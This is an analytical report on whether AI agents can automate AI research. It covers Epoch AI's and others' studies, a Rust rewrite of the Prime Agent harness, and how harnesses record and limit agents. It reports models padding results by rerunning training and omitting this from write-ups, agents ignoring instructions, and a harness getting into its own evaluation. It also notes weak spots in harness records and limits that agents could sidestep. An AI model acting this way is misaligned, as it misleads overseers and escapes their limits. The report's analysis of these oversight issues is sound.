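The prospect of AI systems improving AI models is what worries and excites people most. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing its own successor without human help. According to the site, Anthropic said in June 2026 that this had not happened yet but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

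*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test of one part of that work by the research group Epoch AI. It appeared on 9 October, the same day as the Rust version of Prime Agent. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access, and asked for a new way to improve a model after its initial training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

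On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved 15 percent, and even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. In the full report of the same name, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2 percent, which is treated as no improvement in the summary.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely.

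Epoch AI then tried newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but its version still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started building the method but gave up after several bad experiments. So the models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a looser task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, extra credits for GPUs and full web access to find an answer and write a paper. The original researchers graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, and gave one 2 points out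 of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had done all the engineering without help. Their research judgment was much worse:

- They tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings.
- Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward.
- They finished early with more than half of their model credits unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard.
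- They ignored explicit instructions, including limits on the length of the paper.

A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex produced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. But the scores were low enough that bias seems unlikely to explain them.

These results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

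### How the rewrite could speed up AI research

Although the port did not improve any model, there is a good argument that projects like it matter for the pace of AI research, because much of that research is software work, such as building training systems, writing tests, running experiments and finding bugs. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* asks readers to accept that a great deal of AI research "is essentially reducible to the engineering of software". The Rust port shows that agents can do a large, tedious engineering job in weeks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also managed the engineering but failed at other things.

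AI companies already use agents heavily for this kind of work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labor, whereas in June 2026 agent effort was still below human labor. The top tenth of its researchers by token use each use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at customer prices.

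A lighter harness also makes large groups of agents easier to run, though it saves little money compared with the cost of the tokens. Even if each of Prime Intellect's two rented machines cost a dollar an hour, which is only a guess, two weeks would come to 2 × 336 × $1 = $672, about 1 percent of the $65,000 that the tokens might have cost at the illustrative prices used earlier. Easier coordination may matter more. The daemon passes messages between programs on one machine, so fitting more agents on that machine lets a larger team work together without extra software to connect several machines.

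The best argument that the rewrite counts as self-improvement is that it could help train a better model. Prime Intellect says that no model has yet been trained around Prime Agent and expects large gains from doing so. The rewrite produced more than 2,000 recorded sessions, many of which presumably end with a clear pass or failure. A developer could use such records to train a model to delegate and check work better, and the technical report mentions this use of session records in general. Reinforcement learning also requires running an agent many thousands of times on short tasks in fresh sandboxes, where startup time and memory use add up. If Prime Intellect trains a model this way, the port will have contributed to a better model, but there is no sign yet that it has done so.

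### What translation has that research lacks

But porting a program suits agents unusually well because they can check their work against the original, and research offers no equivalent. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received dozens of rounds of feedback from AI reviewers, who raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. None of those reviews recommended acceptance. The agents needed a different approach, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results, so more reviewers or more rounds would probably not have helped much.

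Prime Intellect's experiments suggest that the harness has a limited effect on research too. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an agent tries to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. The company ran three models in both Prime Agent and a rival harness, and found that the choice of harness made little difference to the final records compared with chance. Rewriting the same harness in Rust should therefore matter even less than switching to a different one.

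The models worked differently in Prime Agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro created about six times as many side experiments per training run as it did in Claude Code, such as tests of ideas on a toy version of the problem. However, Prime Intellect reports in a post about its research experiments that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled already published ones.

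There is also a mathematical limit on what faster engineering can do. If engineering takes up a share *p* of a project's time and agents make it *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose engineering is 60 percent of the work and agents do it ten times faster. The project then goes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06) = 2.2 times faster. With infinitely fast engineering, it would go only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40 percent would take as long as before. Doubling the speed of research would be a very big change, so this isn't a reason to dismiss the port. But choosing ideas, judging results and waiting for computing power would soon become the main limits.

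Nobody knows the value of *p*. Epoch AI has begun to estimate something like it by dividing the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. It calls the list a first attempt.

Studies of ordinary programmers also suggest caution about counting code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But a pull request is only a step toward something useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. OpenAI's count of agent workdays has the same weakness, since it measures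 effort.

### When the rewritten program keeps the records

Reduced human review matters particularly here because a harness, besides helping agents work, keeps the records people use to find out what the agents did and enforces some of the limits on them. Epoch AI's researchers discovered the padded results by reading the transcripts. If a faulty harness had dropped the lines that revealed the padding, the researchers would have had only the models' flattering write-ups to go on.

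Thomas and colleagues describe what their automatic checks covered in enough detail to compare it with these functions:

| What the harness does | Published check |
|---|---|
| Saves each session's history | Comparison of transcripts |
| Sends instructions to the model | Comparison of requests |
| Shows people what subagents are doing | Comparison of screens |
| Resumes work after a crash | Comparison of screens |
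| Carries messages between agents | Check of every message type |
| Stops an agent from messaging outside its family | None named |
| Enforces limits on turns, tokens and time | None named |
| Adds subagents' token use to the total | None named |
| Undoes a bad refinement | None named |

The published checks therefore cover the records better than the limits. The feature audit or the tests for individual tasks may have covered some functions that have no named check, but Thomas and colleagues do not say which ones.

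A fault in a limit is easy to miss because the limit has no effect until a job reaches it. Suppose a user limits a job to 5 million tokens, and the harness should count subagents' tokens toward that total, but the new version counts only the root agent's. Short scripted tests use far fewer than 5 million tokens, so the old and new versions produce the same screens, transcripts and requests. But if a real job starts 50 subagents that use 1 million tokens each, the new version lets it use more than ten times the limit.

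Nothing suggests that agents weakened these functions on purpose, and an ordinary mistake is much more likely. Still, it is awkward for a model to write most of the code that will record and restrict its own later work, with another model as the main reviewer. If both models misunderstood a spending limit in the same way, the error might go unnoticed until someone was billed for the excess.

The danger is smaller than it sounds because Prime Agent was never a strong barrier. It runs the model's code with the user's permissions, so an agent could presumably edit the session files or get around the rule about messages whatever language the harness is written in. Lenton and colleagues report that one harness they tested got into the evaluation itself in an early run, and they recommend confining such programs. Dependable limits have to come from outside the harness, such as a sandbox that shuts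 down after a set time or a spending cap at the model provider. Users can also compare the harness's token total with the provider's count.

People could also focus their review on the code that handles records and limits, which is probably a small part of the program. If it came to 5,000 lines, one person reading 500 lines an hour would finish in ten hours. A few quick tests would also help, such as running both versions with a scripted model and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Both should stop at the same point, whether or not they use subagents.
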